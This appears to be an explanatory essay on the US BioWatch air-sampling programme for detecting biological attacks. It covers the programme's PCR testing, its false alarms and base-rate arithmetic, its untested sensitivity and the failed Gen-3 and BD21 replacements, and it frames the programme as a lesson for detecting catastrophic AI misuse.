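# BioWatch as a warning for systems meant to detect catastrophic AI misuse

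## What is BioWatch, and how does it raise an alarm?

BioWatch is a United States government programme that samples the air in large cities for germs that an attacker might release as a weapon. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began it in 2003 and still runs it. Collectors in more than 30 metropolitan areas draw air through filters around the clock. Workers drive the filters to laboratories, where technicians test them for the DNA of a short list of pathogens. From 2003 through 2014, the laboratories declared 149 alarms, and officials linked none of them to an attack.

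AI developers and governments want to detect when someone uses an AI system to prepare a catastrophic attack, but this is so rare that they have almost no real cases to test a detector on. BioWatch has had the same problem for more than two decades.

### From the anthrax letters to a national network

In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Twenty-two people contracted anthrax and five died, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit of BioWatch by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. The letters made officials more alert to bioterrorism, including much larger attacks in which someone releases an aerosol over a city. An aerosol is a cloud of particles fine enough to float and to reach the lungs.

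An airborne biological attack could go unnoticed for days because there is no explosion or visible plume, and nobody feels ill at first. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026), a notice inviting state and local bodies to apply for money to run the system, argues that by the time patients seek care, the agent may already have spread widely and the best moment for treatment may have passed. BioWatch is meant to shorten that delay by detecting the agent in the air before doctors find it in patients.

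DHS based BioWatch on technology that the Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories had developed and other air-monitoring missions were already using. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, describes the system as "thrown together to meet a perceived national threat". Mauroni, who has followed US biodefence for two decades, finds it odd that DHS did not go to the Department of Defense, which had its own biodefence technology.

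President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days DHS had placed collectors in 20 metropolitan areas. GAO attributes this speed to urgency at the new department, which wanted useful technology in the field even if it was immature. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, later judged that the rush had left too little time for testing.

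In 2005 DHS added ten more metropolitan areas, bringing the total to more than 30. It also put collectors indoors in three places it considered high-threat, and set aside extra capacity for events such as political conventions and major sports fixtures. DHS calls this system Generation 2, or Gen-2. By the time of GAO's audit it had about 600 collectors, most of them outdoors. That averages around 20 per metropolitan area, which is sparse coverage for a large city.

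Officials told GAO that Gen-2 can detect catastrophic attacks, which they defined as attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. The 2001 anthrax letters caused 22, so a repeat of them would fall outside the programme's objective. Outdoor collectors would probably also miss spores that leak from an envelope in a mail room. BioWatch was set up after the letters, but it is meant to detect a different kind of attack, which has never caused casualties on that scale in the United States.

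### Who runs it, and what it costs

Several DHS offices have managed BioWatch. The Science and Technology Directorate ran it until 2007, when the Office of Health Affairs took over. DHS later merged most of that office into a new Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD), as Defense Daily's *New CWMD Office Will Integrate Chem-Bio Needs Into DNDO Business Model* describes. CWMD still managed BioWatch in 2022. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that DHS has since dispersed the office's staff, money and functions, following changes that Congress directed in the 2026 spending bill. A coordinator has replaced the assistant secretary, and Coyle expects this to give the work less weight in the department.

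BioWatch moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that handles disasters. It sits in FEMA's Office of Resilience, under a directorate for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. According to the July 2026 grant notice, the network has more than 600 sampling units in over 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states. DHS says the programme protects roughly a third of the US population, which presumably counts everyone in those areas, whether or not they live near a sampling unit.

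Gen-2 had an annual budget of nearly $87 million in fiscal 2015. The current budget is less clear. The explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) lists $83.7 million for a "Biological Support Program" at FEMA, a line that did not exist the year before. The amount and timing fit BioWatch, but the statement does not name it, and the money may also fund other work. The grant notice offers about $35 million, which covers only local operations: drivers, vehicles, rent and power for the sampling sites and, in some areas, laboratory staff. The grants run to July 2031, so DHS evidently expects people to keep changing filters for several more years.

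### The path of one filter

A collector uses a vacuum system to pull outside air through a filter, which traps particles such as dust, soot, pollen and bacteria. DHS discloses the collectors' locations only to applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The filter stays in place for up to 24 hours. Particles accumulate together during that time, so nobody can tell from the filter when a particular one landed.

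Then a field worker removes it, fits a clean one and drives the used filter to a public health laboratory, which takes up to 4 hours. Workers do this every day of the year. They train in decontamination and in keeping a chain of custody, a record of who held each sample and when. Without that record, a laboratory that found a pathogen might not be able to say with confidence which collector it came from. DHS grades the field teams on measures such as how much of the time the collectors are running and how many filters reach the laboratory on schedule.

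Laboratory work takes up to 8 more hours. Technicians wash the particles off the filter into a liquid and extract their DNA. Any pathogen DNA present may be far too scarce to measure directly, so they copy it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR).

DNA normally consists of two strands wound together, each of which determines the sequence of the other. Heat separates the strands. An enzyme then builds a new partner for each one, using the old strand as a template, so one double-stranded piece becomes two. Repeating the cycle gives four, then eight. If every cycle works perfectly, *n* cycles turn one piece into 2ⁿ, so 30 cycles yield about a billion copies and 40 about a trillion. GAO gives 30 or 40 cycles as the upper end of what laboratories run.

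PCR works as a test because the copying is selective. Short pieces of synthetic DNA, called primers, attach only to matching sequences, and the enzyme starts copying from there. If the primers match a stretch of DNA typical of one pathogen, the reaction makes many copies when that stretch is in the sample and very few when it is absent. Such a test, called an assay, detects only what its designers chose to look for. BioWatch looks for six agents, but GAO counts five because two are so closely related that the programme treats them as one. The assays would stay negative even if some other pathogen covered the filter.

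The laboratory tests each filter in up to two rounds. In the first, called screening, technicians run one assay for each of the five agents. If all five are negative, testing of that filter ends. If one is positive, they go on to verification and run several more assays for the same agent, each aimed at a different stretch of its DNA. They do this because a match on a single stretch is weak evidence. Another organism may carry that stretch too, but it is less likely to carry several of them.

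If verification is also positive, the laboratory declares a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR), the programme's formal alarm. A BAR requires one or more PCR-verified positive results from a single collector, so one filter is enough to trigger it.

The three stages take at most 36 hours in total: 24 for sampling, 4 for transport and 8 for analysis. GAO gives a range of 12 to 36 hours after a collector captures the agent. The lower figure fits a particle captured just before a worker changes the filter, leaving only transport and analysis. DHS has tried more than once to replace this process with a faster one.

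### What a BAR means, and who decides

A BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR) shows that DNA matching a listed agent was on a filter, but not how it got there. PCR copies DNA from dead bacteria as readily as from live ones, and a positive result does not by itself show that anyone has breathed in a dangerous dose. Some of the listed agents also live naturally in many parts of the United States, and they have caused BARs when there was no attack.

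People therefore have to interpret the result, and most of them are local. Each BioWatch area has an advisory committee, or an equivalent group, of public health officials, first responders and other stakeholders. The committee oversees the daily collection and testing. After a BAR, it has to work with the federal programme office and other partners to determine whether there is a risk to public health and how to respond. FEMA now issues the national guidance on whom to notify and how to proceed, and the programme's coordinators help the local groups rehearse.

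This arrangement requires a group to make a hard judgement when it may have very little evidence. To tell an attack from a natural source, its members need evidence beyond the assay, such as results from neighbouring collectors or reports of unusual illness. For this reason, the National Academies argued in 2011 that BioWatch needed closer links to the wider disease surveillance system, so that health authorities would have the information to choose a response.

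### Four terms for judging a detector

*Sensitivity* is how reliably a detector responds when the threat is present. GAO uses two measures of it for a single BioWatch collector and the laboratory that analyzes its samples. The limit of detection is the lowest concentration in the air that the system can detect with a stated reliability. The probability of detection is the chance that the system correctly reports a positive when the air right beside the collector contains a given concentration.

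Neither number shows whether the network would detect an attack on a city, which also depends on the number and placement of collectors, where the attacker releases the agent, and the wind. Even an excellent collector will detect nothing if it is upwind of the release. Officials stated their objective, 10,000 casualties, for a whole city, but a laboratory can measure sensitivity only for individual machines, so relating the two takes considerable further analysis.

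*Specificity* is how reliably a detector stays silent when the threat is absent. Each failure to do so is a *false positive*. GAO mostly uses that term for a positive result when the agent is not there, which is a fault in the test. But a test can also correctly detect an agent that lives in the local soil and was blown onto the filter. For the committee deciding whether to alarm a city, this is still a false positive, because there was no attack and no danger to public health. This broader sense is the useful one for judging a warning system.

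The *base rate* is how often an event occurs among all the cases examined. If 600 collectors each yield one filter a day, the laboratories examine about 219,000 filters a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack contaminates a single filter once in ten years, and that the system always detects it and raises no alarm on 99.99% of the other filters. Over the decade, the laboratories would examine 2.19 million filters and declare about 220 alarms, one of them real. A committee that receives one of these alarms, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of an attack at less than 0.5%.

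The example already assumes perfect sensitivity, so a more sensitive assay could not improve the odds. The assumed specificity is also higher than that of most medical tests.

Nobody knows the true base rate of the attacks BioWatch is meant to detect. In 2011 the National Academies found considerable uncertainty about how likely a biological attack was and how large it would be. The programme office relied on a federal assessment of bioterrorism risk to decide which agents deserved attention, but the Academies had questioned the assessment's method for estimating the probability of an attack in 2008.

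## Why did it raise false alarms, and could it detect a real attack?

GAO found that all 149 alarms from 2003 through 2014 came from the assays for two of the agents. Most came from those for *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever, which can be fatal. If dirty equipment or careless laboratory work had caused the alarms, they would probably have involved all the agents.

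Experts attribute the *Francisella* alarms to a near neighbour, a usually harmless organism whose DNA is similar enough to a listed pathogen's to trigger its test. Infection Control Today's *DNA detectives crack case biothreat look alikes* describes a project that sequenced *Francisella* strains from seawater near Galveston Bay in Texas, a warm spring, an air-conditioning system and some human patients. The relative *F. novicida* and strains like it are abundant across the United States, and the researchers thought they were a likely source of the false positives.

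The designers of the original assays could hardly have known this. Several scientists told GAO that before BioWatch they had no reason to measure how common these relatives were. Designers can test an assay only against strains that someone has collected. Twelve years after BioWatch began, knowledge of how the test strains relate to the organisms actually present around the collectors was still very limited, according to the National Academies' *BioWatch PCR Assays* (2015). Testing against a hundred strains shows little if they do not represent those organisms. The Academies recommended that DHS study old filters, along with soil and water, to learn what normally lives in each place.

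### The Denver alarm

On the closing day of the 2008 Democratic National Convention in Denver, BioWatch tests indicated tularemia bacteria at the convention site. Barack Obama was due to accept the party's presidential nomination that night in an open-air stadium. State health officials deliberated for six hours while laboratories tested more samples from the area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system*. The samples tested negative, the officials decided the alert was wrong, and Obama spoke on schedule.

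Similar scares occurred around the 2004 Super Bowl in Houston and the 2006 baseball playoffs. In each such case, officials had to consider evacuating people, handing out emergency medicines or closing a venue, and they chose to disregard the alarm. A Los Angeles Times investigation in July 2012 made much of this history widely known and also questioned whether BioWatch could detect a real attack. A House committee began its own inquiry that month, and members of Congress later asked GAO for the audit published in 2015.

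### Were these false positives?

DHS said that BioWatch's alarms were not false, because the assays had detected the DNA they were designed to detect. The National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), a review that DHS commissioned at the direction of Congress, records this position and rejects it. Its committee used the term "false alarm" broadly, for any alarm without an attack. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, also used the term, as did other experts GAO consulted.

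An alarm can be false in three ways: the stretch of DNA was not on the filter, it was there but did not come from the listed pathogen, or the pathogen was there but nobody released it. DHS's defence addresses only the first. If the DNA came from a near neighbour, the listed pathogen was not there, so most of the *Francisella* alarms were false positives even in the narrow sense. The defence works better for a listed pathogen that blew in from local soil, because the laboratory identified the organism correctly. The 2015 Academies report says only that opinions vary on what to call these results at the assay level.

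A better assay can distinguish a pathogen from its harmless relatives, but officials need other evidence to tell whether an attacker released the pathogen or it came from the soil.

### New tests, and two years of silence

DHS changed the tests in three steps. In August 2011 it lowered the limit on how many cycles of copying a sample could go through before the laboratory had to call it negative. Faint traces need more cycles to detect, so a lower limit generally reduces false alarms but also some sensitivity. Between November 2011 and December 2012 the programme introduced new screening assays from the Department of Defense. Until then it had used CDC's assays for both screening and verification. The new assays targeted different stretches of DNA, so a sample now had to match more of the pathogen's genome to cause an alarm. In December 2012 DHS also added assays to the verification round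 that distinguish disease-causing *Francisella* from harmless kinds.

The alarms fell from 23 in 2010 to 14 in 2011 and 5 in 2012, according to GAO's yearly counts. There were none in 2013 or 2014.

GAO was cautious about why the alarms later fell. It did not test whether the new assays were responsible, and the annual number had already swung from 4 in 2005 to 31 in 2007 without explanation. In 2008 the programme had also stopped testing for the other agent behind the alarms, after CDC moved it to a lower-threat category. Still, alarms averaged about 15 a year from 2003 through 2012, or about 30 every two years, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain two years with none. The new *Francisella* assays are the obvious explanation.

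But the alarms would also have stopped if the detector had become less sensitive, so counting alarms isn't enough to tell which happened. The fix also isn't permanent, because bacteria keep evolving and researchers keep finding new near neighbours. The National Academies therefore expected the programme to keep adjusting its assays indefinitely.

### What one alarm was worth

Using the actual number of alarms makes the earlier base-rate example more realistic, but it is still only an illustration because the attack rate and chance of detection are invented.

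The 149 alarms over twelve years average 12.4 a year. With 219,000 filters a year, that is roughly one alarm for every 18,000 filters. If an attack comes once in 50 years and the system has an 80% chance of detecting it, 50 years at this rate would produce about 620 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones. About 1 alarm in 780 would be real.

That figure may be somewhat too pessimistic. The programme counts alarms by collector, so one gust of dust that reaches several collectors could count as several alarms. In a review delivered to DHS in October 2009, the National Academies committee wrote of "a few dozen instances", while GAO's figures already add up to 87 by the end of 2008. The gap might exist because the committee grouped alarms by episode. If so, officials faced fewer separate scares than the count suggests, and the odds that any one was real were perhaps two or three times higher.

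The two years without an alarm further improve the odds that an alarm is real. If each filter has an independent chance *p* of raising a false alarm, the chance that *n* filters in a row raise none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The two years covered about 438,000 filters, which rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 1 in 146,000, or 1.5 false alarms a year. With the same assumptions about attacks, at least 1 alarm in 95 would be real. This is a large improvement, but an official who gave antibiotics to a whole district after one alarm could still be wrong nearly every time.

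Health officials distrusted the alarms well before the new tests. According to the Los Angeles Times, CDC scientists told White House aides in 2011 that they would not release emergency medicines based on a BioWatch alert alone. Some local officials told the National Academies committee that they would probably wait for patients to fall ill before distributing preventive drugs. Their caution was reasonable given the odds, but waiting would lose the head start that BioWatch exists to provide.

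DHS made the distrust worse by sharing too little information. It did not always tell public health laboratory directors how sensitive or specific the assays were, although they had to declare the alarms. When a 2005 detection in Washington fell short of a full BAR, local officials learned of it from CDC four to five days later. The committee also criticised the lack of any systematic review of past alarms, which could have helped cities learn from one another. It considered the term "BioWatch Actionable Result" misleading because the result alone would seldom justify action.

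### One in ten million of what?

DHS set a maximum false-positive rate of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, for Gen-3, the automatic replacement it was planning. The National Academies pointed out in 2011, and GAO repeated in 2015, that DHS had not specified whether the rate applied to each detection cycle, to some period of time or to something else.

The requirement would allow one false alarm about every 46 years at the present volume if it applies to each filter, but only one every ten million years if it applies to each year of the whole network's operation.

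On the more lenient reading, the requirement applies to each filter. By the formula above, a system would then have to process about 30 million filters without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. The current network would need 137 years to process that many. In the Gen-3 trials, testers ran 20 tests per agent on the assays and 15 per agent on a larger part of the system. Even if none of the 20 assay tests for an agent had given a false positive, they would have ruled out only false-positive rates above about 14%.

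DHS replied that validating such a rate by experiment is impossible, that testing has to fit a reasonable cost and schedule, and that a national security need could outweigh the lack of validation. GAO answered that if the rate couldn't be validated, the department should find another measure or remove the rate from its key requirements. DHS is right that testing can't confirm the rate, but a requirement that can't be tested doesn't help the department decide whether to buy a machine. A looser limit of one false alarm per 100,000 filters would have been far more useful, because 300,000 filters without a false alarm are enough to support it, and the network handles that many in about 16 months.

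So a programme can learn its false-alarm rate simply by operating for long enough. It cannot learn its sensitivity that way unless somebody attacks.

### Testing without an attack

No one is known to have attacked a BioWatch city with a listed agent, so the system has no known detections of an attack and no known misses. A National Academies workshop volume notes that the value of such a system is hard to measure until a deliberate release sets it off. At a House hearing in 2013, Representative Tim Murphy complained that after ten years the government still did not know whether BioWatch could detect an agent under real conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *BioWatch's chief aim is off-target, U.S. security officials say* (2013), which covered the hearing, adds that two DHS scientists had told congressional investigators about limitations in the system's sensitivity.

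DHS had commissioned tests. GAO examined the four most important ones, which it describes as follows.

| Tester and date | Part of the system | What stood in for the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | The whole chain, from collector to laboratory result | Killed versions of four of the five agents, in a chamber |
| Dugway Proving Ground, 2013 | Washing the filter and extracting the DNA | Killed versions of four of the five agents, in a chamber |
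| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2010 | Trapping particles and washing them off the filter | A harmless substitute for anthrax, and synthetic particles, in a chamber |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, several years | The PCR assays | Purified or copied DNA, with no aerosol |

Only one of these covered the whole chain, and none covered a network of collectors in a city. Testing components separately helps find the weak one, but some of the sample can get lost between steps, so the whole system can perform poorly even if each component works well.

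Much of this was beyond DHS's control. Nobody can release live anthrax over a city to see whether the collectors pick it up. When GAO did its audit, no chamber could hold a collector and the test equipment while safely containing the live agents, though Dugway was building one. The testers therefore used killed agents and simulants, which are safe organisms or particles that resemble the agent in some respects. A killed bacterium may behave differently from a live one, and chamber air differs from city air. Dugway did compare live and killed agents directly, but only for the PCR step.

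The Navy also ran an outdoor demonstration with a simulant for one agent, and the equipment detected it. This is better evidence than a chamber test that the method works in open air. However, the testers did not systematically vary and independently measure the concentration, so they did not learn how reliably the system detects different amounts. They also had to use a different PCR assay from the one BioWatch uses for the real agent.

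GAO thought DHS could have done better within these limits. In 2004 a National Research Council committee proposed testing with killed strains of related organisms, which are safe enough to use in more realistic places than a sealed chamber. DHS said it had followed this approach, but the Dugway test of the whole chain did not use such strains. In 2011 a National Academies committee called for operational tests of Gen-2 in the cities where it was running, with substitutes for the agents where necessary. The committee had not received enough test data to judge the system's performance. DHS did not give it the results of an earlier chamber test that used live agents to test the technology from which BioWatch was adapted.

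The 2015 Academies review was narrower because DHS had asked only about the PCR assays, and mostly about how they performed on DNA already extracted in a laboratory. Even within that scope, the committee noted that false-negative rates are hard to determine in routine operation. It recommended a performance standard for the entire process, from sample collection onwards.

### No pass mark

Better tests alone would not have shown whether BioWatch worked well enough, because DHS had never decided how well it needed to perform. Twelve years after the first collectors were installed, officials told GAO that they still had no technical performance requirements for the system.

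Such a requirement links the sensitivity of each collector to the attacks the network is meant to detect. One could first decide, for example, that the network should detect 90% of attacks that would cause 10,000 casualties, and then work out how sensitive each collector must be, given the number of collectors and their placement. A collector would pass if it tested above that level. Without a required level, nobody could use Dugway's measurements to say how well the network would detect attacks.

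DHS said that computer models filled the gap, but GAO reviewed the models and disagreed. Sandia National Laboratories had simulated many attacks on hypothetical systems, with a range of assumed sensitivities and with collectors in ideal positions. This is a sensible way to study whether to buy many cheap detectors or a few good ones, but it does not evaluate the existing network. The separate models DHS used to choose sites did include a measured sensitivity, but the measurement dated from 2004 and covered only one agent and an earlier version of the system.

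The models also depended on how many particles it takes to make a person ill. For anthrax, the best estimates come from experiments on other primates and are very uncertain. DHS defines its target by casualties, so the size of the release that BioWatch must detect is uncertain too. The more infectious anthrax is, the less of it an attacker has to release to cause 10,000 casualties, and the harder the cloud is to detect. If it is more infectious than the models assume, the system has to detect a smaller cloud than anyone planned for.

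### Which score to report

The site-selection models measured performance by the "fraction of population protected" (Fp), which is roughly the share of simulated attacks that the system detects, with each attack weighted by the number of people it infects. GAO preferred the plain probability of detection (Pd) for attacks that cause more than 10,000 casualties.

Fp and Pd can differ widely. Suppose a model simulates ten attacks, one infecting 500,000 people and nine infecting 20,000 each, for a total of 680,000. A system that detects only the largest attack has an Fp of 500,000/680,000, or 74%, but a Pd of 10%, although all ten attacks are catastrophic by DHS's definition.

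DHS defended Fp by arguing that BioWatch has a public health mission, so detecting the attacks that infect the most people should count most. That is a good reason to use Fp when deciding where to put a limited number of collectors. But the department claimed that BioWatch can detect attacks with 10,000 casualties, and a high Fp does not establish that. When GAO asked how a particular Fp value would show which attacks the system could detect, officials declined to explain.

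### DHS's answer

In its reply, printed with GAO's audit, DHS accepted all four recommendations but disputed several of the findings behind them. It said that Fp did link the tests to attacks and that its models did use measured sensitivities. It promised a single document on the system's uncertainties by April 30, 2016, and listed the completion date for the other three recommendations as "to be determined". In MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds*, however, a DHS spokesman said the department had already carried out the recommendations or was doing so.

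In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds*, GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, summed up the conclusion about BioWatch: "You can't claim it works." He was judging the evidence for the system. GAO did not show that BioWatch would miss a catastrophic attack, and it may well be able to detect one.

Some of the best evidence in BioWatch's favour comes from its false alarms. DHS's reply cites "proven operational success" in detecting airborne organisms of public concern, which presumably refers to these alarms. On ordinary days, collectors trapped bacteria that nobody had released, drivers delivered the filters, and laboratories found the DNA, so the whole chain can work outside a test chamber. But nobody knows how much of each organism was in the air on those days, or how often the same amount went undetected, so the 149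 alarms don't yield a probability of detection. The alarms also came from the assays for only two agents, neither of which was anthrax.

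## Would a faster alarm have helped, and why did the replacements fail?

DHS has tried since 2003 to shorten the 12 to 36 hours that BioWatch needs to produce an alarm. How many lives a faster alarm would save depends largely on how people respond to it.

### From alarm to medicine

After a BAR, local officials check for known threats and may order more laboratory work. They hold a call with their BioWatch committee, and a national conference call usually follows one to two hours later. One official told a National Academies workshop that he takes an extra hour for his own assessment before any national call. Laboratories may also try to grow the organism to learn whether it is alive and which antibiotics it resists.

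If the officials decide the threat is real, they have to work out who breathed in the agent, whether to evacuate anyone and where to hand out medicine. Then they must get drugs from the stockpile to those places, distribute them and record who received them. GAO could not say how long this takes, because it varies from city to city. DHS runs exercises to prepare local officials, but the summaries it gave GAO contained no response times. In some of the summaries, more than half of the jurisdictions said they still needed guidance on how to respond.

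Slow distribution can cause more deaths than a slow alarm. GAO cites Wein and Craft's 2005 model of anthrax attacks. In that model, more people died when detection took 2 days and distribution took 10 than when detection took 5 days and distribution took 2.

Simple arithmetic, which is not from the paper, helps explain this. Suppose medicine goes out at a steady pace, so the average person gets it halfway through distribution. With early detection (2 days) and slow distribution (10 days), the average person gets it 7 days after the attack and the last person after 12. With late detection (5 days) and quick distribution (2 days), the average is 6 days and the last person gets it after 7.

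By the same arithmetic, cutting detection from 36 hours to 6 delivers every dose 30 hours sooner. Cutting distribution from 10 days to 7.5 delivers the average dose 30 hours sooner. A city might therefore gain as much from extra staff and dispensing sites as from a new detector. GAO warned that a city that moves resources from distribution to detection could end up with more deaths. DHS agreed that detection is only one part of a coordinated effort, but BioWatch officials do not control how cities divide their resources.

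A faster BAR also helps only if officials act on it. The health officials who distrusted BARs might have waited longer for other evidence.

### DHS's case for speed

DHS argued that faster detection would reduce casualties and clean-up costs. When GAO asked for evidence, officials called the benefits "common sense" and pointed to models from Sandia National Laboratories. The benefits were plausible, but DHS needed to know how large they would be before it bought hundreds of new machines.

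In Sandia's models, faster detection saved lives, but how many depended heavily on the agent. If an agent takes more than 7 days to cause symptoms, a 4-hour system and a 36-hour system give similar results, since both leave time to hand out medicine before people fall ill. Speed also matters less if hospitals can treat the illness well after it develops.

The models may understate the value of speed because they assumed that preventive medicine works equally well whenever people take it before falling ill, when an early dose may work better than a late one. But many of the estimates also assumed that the system had detected the attack. If it detects only half of all attacks, the expected number of lives saved is half the estimate.

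The clean-up argument for a faster alarm was that officials could stop trains and aircraft from entering a contaminated area and so avoid having to decontaminate them later. According to Sandia, between 250 and 1,750 subway cars can enter Grand Central Terminal in New York in five hours, depending on the hour and the day.

A faster alarm probably helps most in enclosed places like that, where officials can stop the ventilation and keep more people from entering. These steps are easier to reverse than giving antibiotics to a whole district. With Gen-2, a full day's passengers may have passed through before anyone tests the filter.

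DHS also expected automation to save money, but the saving was relative to a testing schedule that Gen-2 generally did not follow. Gen-2 cost about $85 million a year with one test per collector per day, and would have cost $205 million with three. DHS estimated that an automatic system testing six to eight times a day would cost $96 million a year. That estimate left out the purchase of the machines and the local staff who would have to review results around the clock.

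More frequent testing also creates more chances for false alarms, which concerned local health officials. At a fixed error rate per test, six to eight tests a day would have raised the average from 12.4 alarms a year to roughly 75 to 100. The real increase might be smaller, because a sample collected over a few hours contains fewer stray bacteria than one collected over a day.

### Gen-3, the laboratory in a box

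DHS started developing an automatic detector in 2003. The device, which became Gen-3, was supposed to sample the air, analyse it every 4 to 6 hours and send the result over a network, so nobody would have to collect a filter. In 2008 the programme tried an automatic system in New York, but the system crashed repeatedly.

DHS invited bids for a new round of testing that year. Five vendors responded, and DHS chose two, with machines named M-BAND and NG-ADS. AFCEA, a defence trade association, reported in *DHS Cancels BioWatch Gen-3 Acquisition* that Congress provided $34.5 million for field tests in 2009.

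DHS approved the purchase programme in October 2009, before properly justifying it. BioWatch officials later told GAO they knew their statement of need did not come from a systematic study. The department had told them to go ahead because it had already agreed on the solution. Their comparison of alternatives relied on a single measure, cost per test, which tends to favour whichever machine tests most often.

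The trials ran from May 2010 to June 2011. M-BAND underwent two of the tests, failed to meet the requirements in one and did not continue, which left NG-ADS as the only candidate.

Before the field trial, testers at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, checked whether dirt from city air would interfere with the machine's PCR. DHS gave them material washed from used BioWatch filters but did not tell them where it came from. DHS had also mixed washings from different sites, so the cleaner ones diluted the contaminants in the dirtier ones. The testers found no serious interference.

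Then DHS installed the machines in Chicago. Those on underground subway platforms malfunctioned more often than the others, possibly because of metallic dust from train brakes. DHS attributed other problems to petrochemicals near highways. An outside assessment concluded that the Dugway samples contained too little of some contaminants, including brake dust, to represent the worst sites. This was a serious failure because subway stations were among the places where a six-hour detector would have been most useful.

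The testers also did not establish how well the communications network performed in the trials, although officials worried that hackers could plant false results or shut the system down. One vendor kept adjusting its assay chemistry and the software that identified agents, which delayed the tests and raised their cost.

The sensitivity requirement also caused trouble. DHS had based it on what the best PCR machines might achieve, because it had no way at the time to calculate what the network needed. When the technology did not meet the requirement, DHS turned to a Sandia-led study, completed in January 2012. BioWatch officials concluded from the study that relaxing the requirement would not affect public health much, because a faster system could be less sensitive than Gen-2 and still save as many people.

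That is a reasonable trade-off in principle. Suppose Gen-2 detects 80% of attacks and saves 1,000 lives per detected attack, for an average of 800 lives per attack. A faster system that saves 1,200 lives per detected attack would match it by detecting only 67% of attacks. But DHS did not have the figure for Gen-2 that this calculation needs. GAO objected to the relaxed requirement for this reason. DHS disagreed, saying it had linked the change to casualty reduction.

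In September 2012 GAO advised DHS to reconsider both the need for Gen-3 and the alternatives before continuing. DHS agreed and commissioned a new analysis from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which delivered it in December 2013.

DHS also asked the National Academies to hold a workshop in 2013 on technologies for automatic detection. The workshop volume compares four of them and gives the readiness of each on a scale from 1 to 9.

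| Technology | How it identifies an agent | Readiness | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCR | Copies chosen stretches of DNA | 9 | High | High |
| Immunoassays and protein signatures | Uses antibodies that attach to the agent, or the light its proteins give off | 6+ | Moderate | Moderate |
| Mass spectrometry | Breaks the sample into fragments and analyses them | 6 | High | Moderate |
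| Genomic sequencing | Reads the order of the genetic material | 4 | High | High |

PCR was the clear leader and the only one of the four technologies that could both detect and confirm an agent on its own. Sequencing scored lowest on readiness, partly because it still needed software to do the analysis inside the device. But PCR's readiness score of 9 was for a method that laboratories had used for years, not for an unattended device on a subway platform. An independent review had rated all but one of the Gen-3 candidate's critical parts at 7.

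Health officials at the workshop worried instead that they would lose credibility if they closed an airport or medicated healthy people because of a false alarm, so they wanted complete confidence in any machine that would report results without a person interpreting them first.

DHS cancelled Gen-3 on April 24, 2014. In its decision memo, DHS said that the new analysis had not confirmed a benefit large enough to justify the cost of a full switch, and officials added that the system would be too expensive to develop and maintain. GAO thought the decision was good because DHS avoided spending more on a system that had not met its requirements. The trials were late and incomplete, but they exposed the faults in one city before DHS bought machines for thirty cities.

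### BD21, the search for anomalies

DHS then turned to sensors that react to biological particles in general instead of testing for particular agents. Such a sensor shines ultraviolet light on particles as they pass and measures the light that comes back. Biological particles tend to fluoresce, or glow, in a certain range of colours, but pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce a signal in the same range.

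DHS first tried these sensors in an upgrade called Biodetection Technology Enhancement, in which a signal from a sensor would prompt people to test the air on the spot. GAO had advised DHS in 2015 to establish what Gen-2 could do before upgrading it. DHS agreed but went ahead with the upgrade anyway, then abandoned it in September 2018 because of the cost and the high rate of false alarms.

Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), which began in 2019, kept the sensors but added a network and a machine-learning algorithm. Under the plan described in GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), the algorithm would combine readings from biological and weather sensors and learn what is normal for each place. When readings departed from normal, it would send a notification and switch on a collector. First responders would test the sample with portable devices, and a laboratory would make the final identification.

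DHS expected this to take 4 to 9 hours. Most of the time saved would come from collecting a sample as soon as something unusual appeared, instead of leaving a filter in place for up to a day. Officials could also take modest precautions after the portable test, such as diverting a building's air flow, and wait to distribute medicine until the laboratory had confirmed the result.

GAO found that nobody had ever developed or used such an algorithm to detect biological agents in a civilian city. DHS collected outdoor data in 12 areas in 2019 and began collecting indoor data at two New York-area sites in November 2020. It planned to run the new algorithm and the sensors' original software in the same environment to see which raised fewer false alarms. GAO supported that comparison but said it was too early to know whether the algorithm would solve the problem.

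The comparison would not show whether the algorithm missed attacks. If it learned to ignore pollen, it might also learn to ignore an agent that produces a similar signal. In the final design, nobody would test a sample unless the algorithm had first flagged something. If it flagged 70% of attacks and the later tests identified 90% of those, the system would detect 63%. Testing every sample would remove the losses caused by the algorithm, but would save much less laboratory work.

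DHS planned to keep collecting and testing daily samples at first so that it could compare the algorithm with an established method. This was sensible, but it meant BD21 would not reduce laboratory costs in the near term.

The decision on whether to continue developing BD21 slipped from April to October 2021, partly because of COVID-19. Officials said the programme might end at that point if they could not show a realistic way to meet its requirements. GAO had recommended that DHS rigorously assess whether the technologies were ready before making the decision. According to the online status record for GAO's *Biodefense*, DHS had still not acted on this recommendation in May 2022.

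BD21 has not replaced BioWatch, and it is unclear whether the department formally cancelled it, let it lapse or moved its work elsewhere.

DHS is still testing new detectors. In *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026), a senior official in the department's science directorate described boxes throughout the New York subway, each usually holding about 16 detection technologies. Given what happened in Chicago, a working subway is a good place to test them. The directorate may expand this work to cities such as Austin, Miami and Seattle.

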